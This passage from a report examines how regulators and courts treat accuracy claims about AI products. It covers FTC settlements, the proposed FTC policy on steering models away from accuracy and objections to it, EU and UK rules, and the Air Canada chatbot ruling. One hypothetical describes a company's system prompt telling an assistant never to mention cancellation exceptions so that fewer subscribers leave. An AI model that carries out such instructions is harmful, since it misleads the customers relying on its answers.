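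ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order of January 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The obvious evidence would be a comparison in which lawyers assess documents from the service and from human lawyers without knowing which is which.

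The FTC brought a case against Workado over an accuracy claim for its detector, which judged whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. Although the detector was not a chatbot, the claim had the same form as "99% accurate". According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the detector's model was suited only to academic writing, whereas customers submitted marketing content. In testing, it was around 53% accurate on non-academic text written by AI. The 98% figure might still have been roughly right for academic essays.

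In an FTC press release, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The published analysis gives 53% accuracy for AI-written text, but not the share of human writing that the detector wrongly flagged. The comparison needs both figures, because a detector that labelled everything as AI-written would be right about 100% of AI-written text and still be useless.

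The order allows Workado to make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Under the terms the FTC published for comment, the evidence must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". For a configured product, the timeliness requirement could rule out a test of an earlier model. The terms also required Workado to describe its evidence on the product's web pages no later than a day after making a claim, which would let buyers see what a claimed percentage is based on.

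In August 2025, after a public comment period, the FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order. Workado must keep its evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. When the FTC first proposed the order, the maximum civil penalty for violating a final order was $53,088 per violation.

### What the settlements establish

No court or regulator found, after hearing both sides, that Pieces, DoNotPay or Workado had made a false claim. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. According to the FTC's *Decision and Order* in the DoNotPay case, the agency's staff gave the company a draft complaint, and the two sides then signed an agreement that included the order. A company may sign because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more than the settlement.

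The 53% figure for Workado is therefore an allegation, though a specific one based on testing. The Texas allegation is vaguer. The settlements are good evidence of what regulators demand from companies that advertise accuracy, but much weaker evidence of how often the products were wrong.

Cases about error rates are also rare. Fleischaker reports that the FTC began more than a dozen cases over exaggerated AI claims in 2025. But most of the recent cases in DiResta (2026), *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, concern promised earnings or features that did not exist. For example, the FTC alleged that Air AI had misled small businesses about their likely income and about refunds, and the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment. In another case, companies advertised a service that used conversations picked up by smart devices to target adverts. The FTC alleged that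 the service did not listen to conversations and consisted of resold email lists, which can be decided without estimating an error rate.

The 2026 state suits against OpenAI could lead to a contested ruling, but they mainly concern safety. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. One allegation, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, overlaps with accuracy. But the disputed promise is that ChatGPT is safe to use, so a ruling might do little to clarify what evidence a claim like "99% accurate" needs.

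### Rytr and the proposal on steering

The FTC has since withdrawn its AI order against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews. The order had barred Rytr from offering any service for that purpose. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, and the FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December. It reasoned that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself produced deceptive marketing, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know its users would break the law with it. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who objected to condemning a technology because of how someone might use it.

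The reversal doesn't help a vendor with an untested accuracy claim. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool. Workado's was about the seller's own promises, and the FTC made that order final a month after the Action Plan appeared. DiResta calls this a dual approach, in which the FTC acts less against AI tools themselves but continues to act against deceptive claims about them.

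On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had ordered such a statement the previous December, and the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on it (FTC, 2026). The FTC's theory is that AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give accurate and useful answers. A company that secretly designs a system for some other objective may therefore deceive consumers, even if it does so to comply with a state law (Inside Privacy, 2026).

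The FTC does not think that hallucinations from technical limits raise a problem under Section 5 "in and of themselves", but a company could still deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are.

A broadband company's assistant might quote the cancellation fee but omit the exception for customers who move outside the network. If the model dropped the exception by mistake, that is a technical error, and the vendor's exposure depends on what it claimed about accuracy. If the company instructed the model in the system prompt never to mention exceptions, so that fewer subscribers would leave, the company steered the answer. This difference matters, but a subscriber could not tell which had happened without seeing the prompt, because the answer is the same in both cases.

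Companies could change what consumers expect by disclosing a system's objectives, but they could not bury the disclosure in terms of service. The more a disclosure conflicts with what consumers would otherwise expect, the more prominent it would have to be.

The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. A final statement would explain how the FTC intends to enforce the law, but it would not bind companies as a regulation does.

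### Objections to the proposal

In a comment published by the policy group TechFreedom, Sayyed supports the proposal's duty to have evidence for express claims and recommends keeping and expanding the distinction between steering and hallucination. Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC derives one promise for the whole industry from different companies' slogans, many of which are puffery. Under its own 1983 policy, the FTC would need evidence of what consumers took each company's words to mean.

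The proposal relies on a figure that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show how much people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train the models. Someone may accept an answer without checking it while assuming that the company has balanced accuracy against safety and tone. In a passage quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the FTC partly concedes this, accepting that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with clarity, relevance and succinctness.

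Sayyed also finds the proposal selective. Its examples of improper steering involve aims such as equity, but it exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits, which can also frustrate a user's request. The evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single news report about one employee's remarks. Sayyed argues that an agency that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis should meet a similar standard itself.

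Other critics attack the idea of accuracy behind the proposal. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that nobody can turn a language model into a useful product without making choices, so there is no purely factual stage for later choices to depart from. ZwillGen likewise argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) warn against the government making itself "the arbiter of truth".

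The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income consumers, objects to treating the removal of bias as a loss of accuracy. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that view contradicts more than a decade of research. The disagreement is partly about what accuracy should be measured against. If historical records misrepresent a group of borrowers, a model that reproduces those records will be wrong about the borrowers even though it matches its data. Correcting the bias would then make the model more accurate about the borrowers, which is the accuracy that matters to a lender.

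These objections are strongest where people disagree about the right answer or about which objectives a system should pursue. They have little force against a claim such as "99% accurate on questions about your price list", because an employee can look up each price. Sayyed accepts that ordinary deception law applies to such express claims, so a vendor that advertises an accuracy rate needs evidence for it whether or not the FTC adopts the proposal.

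### Rules outside the United States

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to give users clear and immediate notice that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year, without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments to improve its warnings. Like the FTC, the Italian authority was concerned with what users had been led to expect, and it did not require DeepSeek to reduce its error rate.

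Advertising industries also run their own bodies to review claims for accuracy, such as the National Advertising Division in the United States. Its decisions don't have the force of law, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and claimants' lawyers refer to them. The division has repeatedly objected to demonstrations that show performance the product can't consistently deliver, and to productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. In 2025, for example, it reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot and concluded that a survey in which users said they were more productive did not establish that they were. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that advertised "95% of customers find our answers accurate".

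In the UK, where the broadband company does business, the advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It allows obvious exaggeration that people are unlikely to take literally. The Advertising Standards Authority can tell a company to withdraw an advert but cannot fine it.

EU consumer law lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A separate directive on misleading advertising gives them similar powers over claims made to other businesses.

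The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act doesn't set one minimum percentage for all of them. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, even if they never advertise them.

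These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An assistant that only answers questions about broadband would probably not count as high-risk, so its vendor would not have to declare an accuracy level under Article 15.

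### When a chatbot misinforms a customer

Advertising rules govern what the vendor tells the broadband company. The assistant's statements to subscribers can create a separate liability, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) illustrates. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within that period, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

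Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there.

Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

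Unlike the settlements, this was a ruling in a contested case. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place around the time ChatGPT first appeared, so the software may not have used a large language model. The tribunal's reasoning depended on who had published the wrong answer and whether a customer could rely on it, not on the technology.

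A British court would not have to follow the tribunal, but the broadband company could face a similar claim. Suppose the assistant tells a subscriber with four months left that leaving costs £15, she cancels, and the company bills her £60. She could argue that the company should honour the lower figure. A link to the full terms beneath the answer might not protect the company, and the vendor's assurance that the assistant "sticks to the facts" would not be a defence to her claim. Whether the company could recover the £45 difference from the vendor would depend largely on their contract, and a standard contract may exclude such losses.
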